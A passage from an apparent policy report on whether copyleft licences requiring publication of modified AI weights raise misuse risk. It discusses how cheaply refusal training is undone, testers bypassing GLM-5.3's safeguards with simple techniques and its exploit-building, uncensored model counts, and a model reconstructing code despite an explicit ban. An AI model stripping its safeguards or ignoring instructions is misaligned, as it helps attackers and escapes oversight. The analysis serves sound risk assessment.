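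The London and Munich rulings conflict on what a model is, partly because the evidence differed. The London judge found that the model before her stored no copies, while in Munich GEMA could show a model reproducing the songs. A later court might decide that a model contains only the works it can readily reproduce. That would help only a few copyleft programmers, because each would have to get the model to reproduce their own code, and most files probably leave no recognisable trace in it.

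Memorisation could even prevent publication. The Munich court ordered Suno to stop storing the songs in its models and to stop offering the model trained on them in Germany. If a model had memorised both a GPL program and a pop song, the programmer might demand that the developer release the model under the GPL, while the songwriter could forbid any release. Under version 3 of the GPL, a distributor who can't meet both obligations may not distribute the program.

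### Whether people follow existing licences

Jewitt and colleagues checked how well people follow permissive licences, which require far less than copyleft. They started with the 1.9 million models listed in August 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and datasets. They used information from uploaders to link datasets to the models trained on them, and models to applications on the code-sharing site GitHub, which gave them 124,278 complete chains from dataset to application.

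They then selected the 28,724 chains in which all three parts carried an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label. Software searched the files for the licence text and the copyright notice, which these licences require people to keep.

| | Number checked | Full licence text | Licence text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

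Large organisations did no better. Among 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations, only seven had both.

Some of these failures aren't breaches. A developer that owns a model can't infringe its own copyright by leaving out the licence text, though the omission leaves users unsure of their rights. A better test of compliance is whether people keep a notice that the original included. In 16 of 58 links from properly documented datasets to models, the model kept the dataset's notice. In only 121 of 2,104 links (5.75%) from properly documented models to applications, the application kept the model's notice. The low rate for applications may exaggerate the problem, because an application that only downloads a model by name when it runs may not be distributing a copy.

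The audit didn't cover copyleft licences, so it can't show how many people would obey a duty to publish, but it does show that people routinely neglect a licence condition even when they would lose nothing by meeting it. The cause may be habit more than defiance, since GitHub users expect a licence file, whereas Hugging Face users usually just pick a licence label for the model's description page. A better upload form might fix much of this neglect, but it wouldn't get a company to give away a model it had paid to fine-tune.

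The audit also shows how hard enforcement would be. Only 29.6% of the models on Hugging Face have a declared base model. Some of the rest are original, but when a modified model's base is undeclared, the base model's developer may not know there is anyone to sue. A model on a private server is even harder to trace, because outsiders see only its answers.

### Who would publish

A publication duty would therefore affect companies much more than fraudsters or anonymous hobbyists. A company with a registered address, customers and investors has good reasons to comply. Its customers may ask which licences its product depends on, and the original model's developer knows where to send a legal letter. A fraudster who fine-tunes a model to write scam messages already risks prison and is unlikely to worry about a copyright claim. An anonymous hobbyist would be hard to find.

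Past enforcement doesn't suggest that developers would pursue such people. After the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, the company sent takedown requests to websites hosting copies. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as the copies spread and people contested the requests. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use, though people were openly using image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that provided such pictures, but under consumer protection and competition law, which doesn't depend on who owns the weights.

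This selection effect weakens one version of the concern. A licence would rarely force criminals to reveal their unrestricted versions, and people who want to share such versions don't need a licence that requires them to.

It leaves a different version in place, because the companies that comply are also the ones most likely to have added restrictions of their own. Publishing a model's weights releases only the restrictions trained into them. If a tutoring company fine-tunes a model to refuse more requests than the original did and then publishes the weights, the new refusals come with them, and anyone who wants a less restricted model is better off with the original. The security company, by contrast, would be releasing its more permissive weights without its identity checks.

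So a publication duty could penalise the security company for being honest, while a criminal kept a similar model private. But the company could avoid the duty by starting from a permissively licensed model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* classifies 61.4% of 500 leading models as permissively licensed. A company that knows from the outset that its model will be dangerous in the wrong hands has good reason to choose one of these. The duty is more likely to affect a company that built a harmless product on a copyleft model and later adapted it for sensitive work.

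## Which published parts help someone remove restrictions

If a company is required to publish its modified model and complies, the parts it releases determine what recipients can do with the model. Recipients who get the weights can usually remove the built-in restrictions with little effort.

### Why refusals are easy to undo

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest round of training, when it processes trillions of tokens of text. Casper and colleagues cite several studies that support this. The text might include chemistry textbooks, security bulletins and crime novels, and the weights retain much of their content. The training that produces refusals comes later, uses far fewer examples and has a narrower aim. For example, it makes a refusal the most likely reply when someone asks how to open a neighbour's front door, but leaves what the model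 has learned about locks mostly in place.

Refusal training therefore changes how a model tends to respond more than it changes the information the model contains. A model trained to refuse harmful requests can still contain the information needed to answer them.

The main evidence that safety training leaves restricted abilities in a model's weights is how little it takes to reverse that training. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, says people can remove safeguards from open-weight models "quickly and cheaply". Even fine-tuning designed to resist tampering can be reversed within minutes, with only dozens of training examples. That is too few to teach a model virology or network security, so if those abilities return, they must already have been in the weights.

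Casper and colleagues report that developers find it hard to remove knowledge from a model once it has learned it. Leaving an entire scientific field out of the training text seems to give more durable protection, but filtering the text to change a model's habits, such as how readily it refuses, does not. Restoring missing knowledge requires finding it and teaching it to the model, which is much more work than changing a habit.

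Developers train a model to refuse requests by adjusting its weights, so anyone who has the weights can adjust them again to remove the refusals. With a hosted model, this requires the provider's cooperation. Some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models, and Casper and colleagues cite studies in which researchers brought out harmful behaviour that way. But the provider runs the training, so it can inspect the customer's examples and delete the resulting model. It can't do either for a copy on somebody else's machine. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can at most make removing them more burdensome.

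Restrictions can also weaken by accident. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe at release. A retailer that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service transcripts might weaken the model's refusals without noticing, and under a publication duty it would then have to publish the weakened version.

### What testers found in GLM-5.3

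GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), shows that a very capable model can reach the public with only weak restrictions. Z.ai announced it in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had trained it to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai then held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access under controlled conditions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai later released the model's 320 billion weights under the MIT licence. The licence doesn't require people who modify the model to publish the result.

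The American AI company Anthropic tested whether GLM-5.3 could build exploits (working attacks on software flaws) by itself from start to finish, and whether the model's safeguards would prevent misuse (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had announced five months earlier and offered only to trusted defenders.

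GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, producing a working attack in 12% of attempts compared with 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That difference is small for an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 20 attempts would produce at least one working attack 92% of the time with GLM-5.3 and 95% of the time with Mythos Preview. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that fails to exploit a flaw once will often fail again, but the two models would still be close.

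In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks didn't succeed against safeguarded Claude models.

The second comparison is somewhat uneven. Casper and colleagues name Anthropic among the developers that often combine safety training with content classifiers and enforcement of their usage rules, while a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 has only its safety training. The result therefore doesn't show that Claude's built-in restrictions would hold if somebody had its weights. Part of the difference may come from Z.ai's weaker training, and part from the service-side restrictions that any model loses when its weights are published.

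Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and sells access to hosted models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a free, downloadable rival is dangerous. But other testers' results make Anthropic's main findings more credible.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic published its own. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks so far. AsiaOne reports that CAISI put the model about four months behind the leading American systems, which is roughly the time between the announcements of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

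*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security company, tested Z.ai's official release of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Each attack had several stages that depended on one another, and the model had to choose a route, recover from failures and reach a target inside a network. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

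Z.ai's own figures show a bigger gap, but they compare GLM-5.3 with a later rival, Mythos 5. The journalists Baptista and Chen report both models' scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a given flaw into a complete exploit, and on a timed test of attack development.

| Test | Who reported it | GLM-5.3 | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a working exploit | Anthropic | 12% | 14% (Mythos Preview) |
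| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed | Irregular | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra, on a different set) |
| ExploitBench score | Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| Attack-development tasks in two hours | Z.ai | 105 | 181 (Mythos 5) |
| Attack-development tasks in six hours | Z.ai | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) |

noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that CyberGym, another benchmark on which Z.ai advertised a high score, does not measure the ability to find new vulnerabilities. In the paper that introduced CyberGym, AI systems caused 759 crashes, but manual review confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws.

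Memory may also explain some of GLM-5.3's success. In a separate test, Irregular asked the model to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. The model repeatedly reconstructed code this way even when the researchers explicitly banned it. The finding casts doubt on some tests of skill. It also shows that a model can carry a lot of its training material in its weights, and that an instruction may do little to keep that material out of its answers.

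Open-weight models other than GLM-5.3 also have weak restrictions on hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the previous model's safeguards and security as mixed. The safeguards allowed help with exploit development and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison. When CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations.

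If the official GLM-5.3 refuses none of a tester's hacking tasks, as Irregular found, an attacker has little need for a version without refusals. A duty to publish such a version would therefore hardly change what people could do with the model in cybersecurity. The duty could matter more for subjects on which the original model's refusals are stronger, or for models whose developers put more work into refusals.

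### What each part of the blueprint adds

A rule may require publication of all of a modified model's components or only some of them. The components differ greatly in how much they help someone remove the safety restrictions, and some are useful only to a person who already has the weights.

| Part | Without the model's weights | With the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture description | Almost no help | Needed to run the model, but normally comes with the weights |
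| Training code | Helps a well-funded team train its own model | Saves some work |
| Safety training data | Shows what the developer wants the model to refuse | May show where the refusals are thin |
| External filters | May help people evade the filters of a hosted service | No help, because a private copy doesn't have to use them |

**The architecture description** contains neither the model's knowledge nor its refusals. For example, noze quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share the same base model and that every gain in GLM-5.3 came from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Someone with only a description of the shared design couldn't run either model or tell which one was better at hacking.

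They could try to train their own model from the description. But OpenAI's much smaller gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours to train, which would cost $4.2 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour, excluding data and staff. A team with that much money doesn't need a rival's published description to train a model.

An architecture description of a fine-tuned model usually adds nothing, because anyone can already download the same description with the original model.

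**The weights** matter most because they hold both the model's abilities and its built-in restrictions. Someone who has them needs only a little software to run the model or train it further, and for a well-known architecture that software is already public. Z.ai acknowledged, in a post that Axios quotes, that it can't control how people modify or use GLM-5.3 once the weights are released.

A model's size limits who can take advantage of this. If Z.ai stored GLM-5.3's weights as compactly as OpenAI stored those of gpt-oss-120b, the file would take up about 180 gigabytes, which is too much for an ordinary home computer but not for rented servers. Someone who can't afford to modify a large model may still be able to pay for a few hours of server time to run one that somebody else has modified.

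A rule about weights also has to address partial files. Fine-tuning sometimes produces a small file of adjustments, which is as useful as a full set of weights if the original model is public. A checkpoint from before refusal training can be even more useful than the finished weights to someone who wants an unrestricted model, because it has no refusals to undo.

**The training code** adds much less for someone who already has the weights. General-purpose fine-tuning software is widely available, so the developer's own code mostly saves time. That code might reveal settings useful to a competitor, but someone who only wants to weaken the model's refusals doesn't need to repeat the original training.

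Publishing code that teaches a dangerous skill poses a different risk, because it could spread the skill to other models. GLM-5.3 became good at hacking partly by practising finding flaws in controlled environments. If a publication duty covered such environments, a competent team could use them to train another model, perhaps one with no restrictions to begin with. inno3's proposed note on copyleft licences covers training code, but a practice environment has features of both code and data, so a court might have to decide whether it counts as training code.

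**Safety training data** typically includes requests the model should refuse, along with suitable replies. A reader could learn from it which harms the developer tried to prevent and perhaps which ones it overlooked. Some datasets also contain harmful answers as examples of what to avoid, and publishing these could be dangerous even if no one trains a model on them.

But UK AISI's account of how quickly safeguards can be removed suggests that people can already undo refusals without seeing the examples that produced them. The dataset is convenient but not necessary for someone who has the weights, and it gives anyone else at most some hints about how to word a request to a hosted model. It has considerable value for outside researchers, who could use it to check what the developer trained the model to refuse, and for smaller developers who want to train their own refusals.

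The data used to teach a model its skills may be more hazardous than the data used to teach it to refuse. Detailed attack reports, unlike polite refusals, could help someone train any model in those skills.

**External filters** don't restrict private copies of the model, so publishing them puts only the hosted service at risk. Someone who has the filter can study what it blocks without the provider noticing, which may make it easier to get a request through. Language filters are imperfect, so keeping them secret probably adds a little protection, although security engineers generally prefer defences that still work when attackers understand them.

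Publishing filters also has benefits. UK AISI considers filters useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse. If they are published, a small company that wants to build a safe product on an open-weight model might not have to write its own.

A narrower publication duty can therefore help more with removing restrictions than a broader one. The Fair AI Public License covers the weights but not the datasets, and the weights are the only part recipients need to remove restrictions. Contextual copyleft could expose trade secrets and hazardous text, but it would help much less with removing restrictions if its final wording left out the weights.

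### A company that adds restrictions

Suppose the tutoring company from the previous section trains its model to give hints instead of writing pupils' essays, and to refuse to discuss methods of self-harm. The original model's licence has a network-use clause, so the company has to offer the weights of its stricter version to the schools that use it. One school posts the weights online.

Anyone could already download the less restricted original, so publishing the stricter version doesn't help someone who wants to avoid the tutor's rules. Other tutoring companies can adapt the stricter version instead of training their own.

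Publishing the weights may still hurt the tutoring company. A pupil could try different wordings at home until one got the tutor to write an essay, then use that wording on the school's hosted version. The company couldn't monitor the practice attempts. The harm would mostly be to the company's own product, because a pupil who just wanted an essay could have asked the original model.

The case changes if the company taught the model something new along with the restrictions. For example, a chemical manufacturer might fine-tune a model on confidential accident reports so that its engineers could ask about toxic compounds, and then train it to refuse questions about making them. Publishing the weights would give outsiders a model that had learned from those reports, protected only by refusals that they could undo. The public would gain a new and possibly dangerous ability, even though the manufacturer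 could honestly say that it had made the model stricter.

A regulator judging whether publication was safe would therefore have to find out what the fine-tuning had added besides refusals. This would mean testing the model with its restrictions weakened, which UK AISI considers a crucial step before any open-weight release. Comparing refusal rates before and after fine-tuning wouldn't reveal what else had been added.

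### A service that removes restrictions

Suppose someone removes the refusals from an open-weight model and sells access to the modified model through a website. Under a network-use clause, the operator has to offer the modified weights to the site's users.

The public already had the website and the original model with its refusals, and anyone who knew how could remove those refusals. Publication adds a finished unrestricted version that anyone can run privately. This doesn't give the model new knowledge, so the most a user can get from it is roughly what was already in the original weights.

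Publication mainly saves a skilled user some work, and probably not much, since UK AISI judges that removal is quick and cheap. People who lack the skill gain more, especially if the operator removed the restrictions carefully enough to leave the model's other abilities intact. But they could already use the website, and other people have voluntarily shared many unrestricted versions.

Publication makes a bigger difference to control over how a model is used. A website's operator may keep payment records, notice a customer who is writing threats and close the account. The police can serve a warrant on the operator, and a hosting company can take the site down. These measures don't work on copies that users have already downloaded. Someone who writes scam messages with a private copy might not leave the trail that using the website would.

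Operators can also remove some restrictions and keep others. A site for novelists might let its model describe murders in detail but filter out threats against real people. If the operator published only the modified weights, recipients would get the more permissive model without the filter.

Some people have good reasons to want a less restricted model. Axios reports that Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after guardrails on American models blocked its requests for help. Such an investigator might prefer to run a private copy of the model rather than use somebody else's website, because the evidence could contain passwords or customers' records.

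How much this case adds depends heavily on the original model. GLM-5.3 attempted every offensive task that Irregular gave it, so removing its restrictions would not have eliminated any refusals on those tasks. Removing restrictions would change more in a model that firmly refused to help with biological weapons, provided it had learned something dangerous about them.

### A specialist version for approved clients

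In the third case, a model is better at a sensitive task than any model the public can download. Leading developers already make such models and limit who can use them. According to Baptista and Chen, Mythos is a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) says OpenAI made its specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and more capable in June 2026. Z.ai planned to reserve GLM-5.3's most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users.

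These companies built on their own models, so no copyleft licence forces them to publish. But suppose the security company with forty approved clients starts from a copyleft model about as capable as GLM-5.3 and trains it until it performs like Mythos 5. The clients use the model through a website, and the licence entitles each of them to the weights.

Z.ai's timed test gives a rough idea of what the public would gain. In six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Mythos 5 also completed more in two hours than GLM-5.3 did in six. If the modified Mythos 5 were published, outsiders who previously had GLM-5.3 could use a stronger model already trained not to refuse.

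The example assumes that a company can improve a model this much by fine-tuning it. This seems possible, because Z.ai says all of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training, and it announced the model only about two months after releasing GLM-5.2. But Z.ai is one of China's leading AI companies. A small security firm would probably improve a model less, perhaps in a narrow field such as industrial control systems, and the public would then gain less.

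The clients' right to pass the weights on also weakens the vetting. For illustration, if each of the forty clients had an independent 2% chance of doing so within a year, there would be a 55% chance that at least one did. Careful vetting of each client may therefore not be enough.

Vetted access mostly gives defenders a short head start. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a model as capable. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

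If the security company had to publish its model on the first day, defenders could lose several months to find and fix flaws. The loss would be much smaller if the company published half a year later, when the public might already have a similar model.

People could also find those flaws without the company's weights. Axios reported in June that researchers can already find many of the same bugs as models like Mythos without using those models. The security firm Aisle claimed that its own AI agents had outperformed Mythos in several tests. These alternatives reduce what an expert attacker would gain from the published model, but they do less to limit what it could offer someone with little experience.

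Defenders outside the forty approved clients could also benefit. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a popular piece of software is unlikely to be on a security company's client list, but either could use the published model to look for weaknesses before an attacker does. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge the benefit to defenders even as they criticise GLM-5.3's safeguards. However, after a defender finds a flaw, someone still has to write a fix and thousands of users may have to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated.

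## How much publication adds to what people can already get

A published model helps someone only if they had no equally good alternative, such as an existing model, a search engine, a textbook or a hired expert. The marginal risk of a release is the danger it adds beyond these alternatives. A model that writes flawless scam messages adds very little risk if people can already download ten others that do the same, even though it sounds dangerous when a tester describes it alone.

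The term became central to a debate about open foundation models, large general-purpose models that others can download and adapt. In several 2023 studies, researchers warned that such models could help people make biological weapons. Critics replied that the researchers hadn't checked how far the same people would get with the internet alone. In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a method based on this objection in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Under this method, anyone who claims a danger should first describe the threat, then the risk and defences that exist without open models, and then give evidence of how much risk open models add and how hard it would be to defend against. Few of the studies they reviewed had done all this. They concluded that there was too little research to say how much open models added to the risk of cyberattacks or bioweapons.

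In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration applied much the same test in a report for the president. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. That advice is out of date because the models of 2026 are far stronger than those of 2024, but developers still use the test.

A duty to publish modified models adds risk only when it leads someone to release a model they would otherwise have kept private, or to release it sooner. If a hobbyist removes the refusals from a popular model and already planned to post the result, a licence that requires posting it adds no risk.

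### Who gains from a finished version

A published unrestricted version of a model saves a skilled person perhaps an evening's work, but someone who can install an app and has never trained a model depends on that version being available. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, makes this distinction in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article by Stokel-Walker (2026) for the newsletter Transformer. He says determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is very different from offering finished models to everybody.

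Publication gives access to people who could run an unrestricted model but could not make one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people want an unrestricted version of some model, 500 of them (5%) could make one, and 6,000 (60%) could run one that somebody else had published. If everyone who could make a version could also run it, publication gives 5,500 more people access.

The duty isn't responsible for all of those people, because a volunteer might have published the model without it. The calculation therefore needs a third figure:

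added users = people who want it × (share who could run it − share who could make it) × chance that the duty caused the publication

The duty adds 550 people on average if that chance is 10% and 4,400 if it is 80%, even though the model and its users are the same in both cases.

The share of people who could make a version is probably rising. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes how removing guardrails used to take time and deep expertise but became far more accessible within months. As that share rises, publication makes less difference. If 40% could make a version, publication would add 2,000 people instead of 5,500, because more of the 6,000 could have made one themselves. The same number of people would end up with an unrestricted model, but fewer of them would have needed the published one.

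Hardware limits how many people could run a large open-weight model. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, about 24 times as much as those of gpt-oss-120b, and would take about a day and a half to download over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, suggests that an attacker could run GLM-5.2 privately on eight of Nvidia's H200 processors "in a warehouse somewhere". Eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, so Kimi K3 would need at least twelve just to hold its weights. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from April 2026, makes the related point that judging the risk of an open model in Mythos's class requires knowing what it takes to build and deploy a model that big.

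The table gives invented figures for all three situations. For the very large model, the invented figures are that only 3% of the 10,000 could run it and 1% could make an unrestricted version.

| Illustrative case | Could make one | Could run one | Added by publication | Added by the duty, at 10% | Added by the duty, at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that fits on a home computer | 5% | 60% | 5,500 | 550 | 4,400 |
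| Same model, after removal becomes easier | 40% | 60% | 2,000 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Very large model | 1% | 3% | 200 | 20 | 160 |

Hardware is a weaker barrier than the last row suggests. Compressed copies need less memory, and people can rent processors by the hour. Saxe also expects criminals to run open models on their own servers and sell access, as they already do with malware. Their customers would need neither skill nor hardware, so the share who could use even a huge model might return to 60%. But one competent operator would be enough to supply them all, and could probably remove the model's refusals without waiting for someone else to publish a modified version.

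The calculation also counts people rather than measuring harm. Many of the 10,000 would be novelists, security researchers or people who find refusals annoying. If 2% of them meant harm, the duty would add 11 such people in the first row at 10%, and 88 at 80%. Even these figures may be too high, since the most capable criminals are more likely to be among the 500 who need no help. But scams take more persistence than skill, so a beginner with a model that doesn't refuse could cheat a lot of people.

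### Whether a volunteer would have published it

One volunteer is enough to put an unrestricted version online. If each of the 500 people who could make one had an independent 1% chance of posting it, there would be about a 0.7% chance that nobody did. People's decisions aren't really independent, and a model that few people care about might attract no volunteers. For a popular model, though, 10% looks like a high estimate of how often an unrestricted version would be online only because the rule required it.

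*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study in *Future Internet*, searched Hugging Face for the labels that people give to models without restrictions and found 8,608 repositories, the pages that hold models' files. It then tested 20 representative models on unsafe requests, such as requests for election disinformation or help with evading regulations. The modified models complied with 80% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones. Some modified models with 14 billion weights complied as readily as others with 70 billion. However, a small model that agrees to everything may still give poor answers.

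Other researchers have produced quite different totals, mostly because they counted different things.

| Source | Period covered | What the figure covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Published in 2025 | Candidate models from searches, directories and apps | 17,104 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Published in October 2025 | Repositories whose labels suggest weaker restrictions | 8,608 |
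| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Repositories linked to removing restrictions, including copies | 12,360 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with one of a few common labels | Over 6,500 |

The largest figure, from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, is a count of candidates. The researchers confirmed only 1,218 of them as unrestricted, based on the models' descriptions. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* used "roleplay" as a search term, which must have brought in some models whose makers cared more about fiction than about refusals. Because the studies counted models differently, the table doesn't show that the supply rose and fell.

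For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs used an AI model to sort 17,727 candidate repositories and identified 3,471 original unrestricted versions and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies per original. Of the people who made the originals, 61% published only one model. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. The two groups overlap only a little, and the copiers seem to work from whatever is public, without arranging anything with the makers.

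A company could therefore comply with a publication duty by posting weights too large for almost anyone to run at home, and within days volunteers might compress them to fit an ordinary computer. If the company later withdrew its own files, the copies would remain under other people's accounts. In the calculation, the volunteers' work raises the share of people who could run the model.

That share seems to matter more than the number of versions available. After November 2025, when new software automated much of the work, production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338. But the number of new applications built on unrestricted models had already started to climb in mid-2025, as the models became easier to install. 10a Labs classed 25% of the 1,643 applications it found as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve either honest or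 harmful purposes. Of the models and copies, 41% had 3 to 8 billion weights, a size that suits a laptop or a home graphics card.

All this makes the 10% scenario plausible for an unrestricted version of a model that is already public. Volunteers also work quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Stokel-Walker reports that by early October Hugging Face had taken down a modified version that its maker advertised for hacking. If a duty to publish had forced a company to release a similar version in September, people would have had access to one a few weeks earlier at most.

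The security company with forty clients, by contrast, keeps its specialist model only on its own servers, so volunteers have no weights to post. They could publish an unrestricted copy of the model the company started from, but that copy would lack the skills the company added. Unless a client or an employee leaked the weights, only the duty to publish would make them public, so 80% may be too low in this case.

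### Image models and sexual deepfakes

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* leaves out models that generate pictures, partly because they have far fewer weights and people more often run and modify them at home. The best-known study of modified image models is *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt at the Oxford Internet Institute. They found almost 35,000 downloadable versions, each made to depict a specific real person. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of these versions, 96% depicted women, and many of the descriptions hinted at sexual images made without consent. Some subjects were celebrities, but others had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Transformer, the newsletter that published Stokel-Walker's article, reported in June 2026 that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making fake nude pictures of senior American political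 figures.

When an image model is trained on one woman's photographs, nearly all the risk to her comes from that model, even though 35,000 similar models already exist. Models trained on other people's photographs don't help anyone make pictures of her. By contrast, the thousandth language model that will write scam messages adds little risk, because the other 999 already do the same job.

A publication duty would probably lead to the release of few extra models of this kind, since the people behind those in the Oxford study had already shared them freely. It could matter more for a website that sells sexual pictures but keeps its models private. However, an operator who already ignores the law on such pictures is unlikely to comply with a software licence.

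### How developers measure what a release adds

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous others could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it for biology on tasks related to creating threats, with access to web browsing, and for cybersecurity on hacking puzzles. They then compared these versions with other companies' open-weight models and with closed models.

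The modified versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the level the company calls "High" capability in both biology and cybersecurity. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it didn't advance the frontier much. According to OpenAI's model card, on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

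Only the comparison with other open-weight models measures marginal risk. The comparison with o3 shows how capable the modified model was, but a person who wanted help with a weapon couldn't count on using o3 instead, because OpenAI hosted it and could add restrictions to the service.

The study is a good model for judging a release, and better than testing whether the finished product refuses harmful requests. But OpenAI was deciding whether its own product was safe to release, and the study covered only two fields and measured test scores, which are an imperfect guide to real attacks. OpenAI also used its own training software, which is among the best in the world, so the researchers probably got more capability out of the model than most attackers could have in 2025, though training methods have improved since.

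OpenAI kept its adversarial versions private, which even the GPL and the AGPL would have allowed. Only a licence that required people to publish private modifications too would make this sort of safety test hazardous. A company testing somebody else's model might then decide not to run the test.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a similar decision about Inkling and Inkling-Small, the company's 2026 open-weight models. Because neither was among the most capable models available, the company mostly asked whether they added material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. After its own tests, tests by four outside organisations and a worst-case fine-tuning study, it concluded that they probably did not. But it considered such a finding "important but not sufficient". A model no more capable than its rivals could still make a harmful ability easier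 to use, for instance because it handles images and sound or because people can adapt it more easily. In the calculation above, this would raise the share who could run or use it from 60% to perhaps 70%.

Comparing each release only with the models already out can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If every new model is 5% more capable than the one before, each release adds little, but after ten releases the public has a model 63% more capable than the one it started with. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk. To detect the total increase, someone has to compare new models with a fixed point, such as what was public two years earlier, or with a level of ability that would be dangerous no matter who reached it first.

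### How long a head start lasts

The gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how soon the public would have got something like the security company's specialist model anyway.

UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, based on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones for a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did noticeably worse in the simulation, and fell behind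 even a closed model that was never at the frontier.

UK AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it had fewer of them. The simulated networks also lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, so success there wouldn't necessarily carry over to a well-guarded company. On the other hand, the testers made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, which could make the gap look slightly too wide. Refusals had little effect. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, mainly ones that involved reverse-engineering software, but it usually answered after a few more tries.

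A full run of the network simulation cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Somebody could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, and the extra attempts may make up for some of its lack of skill.

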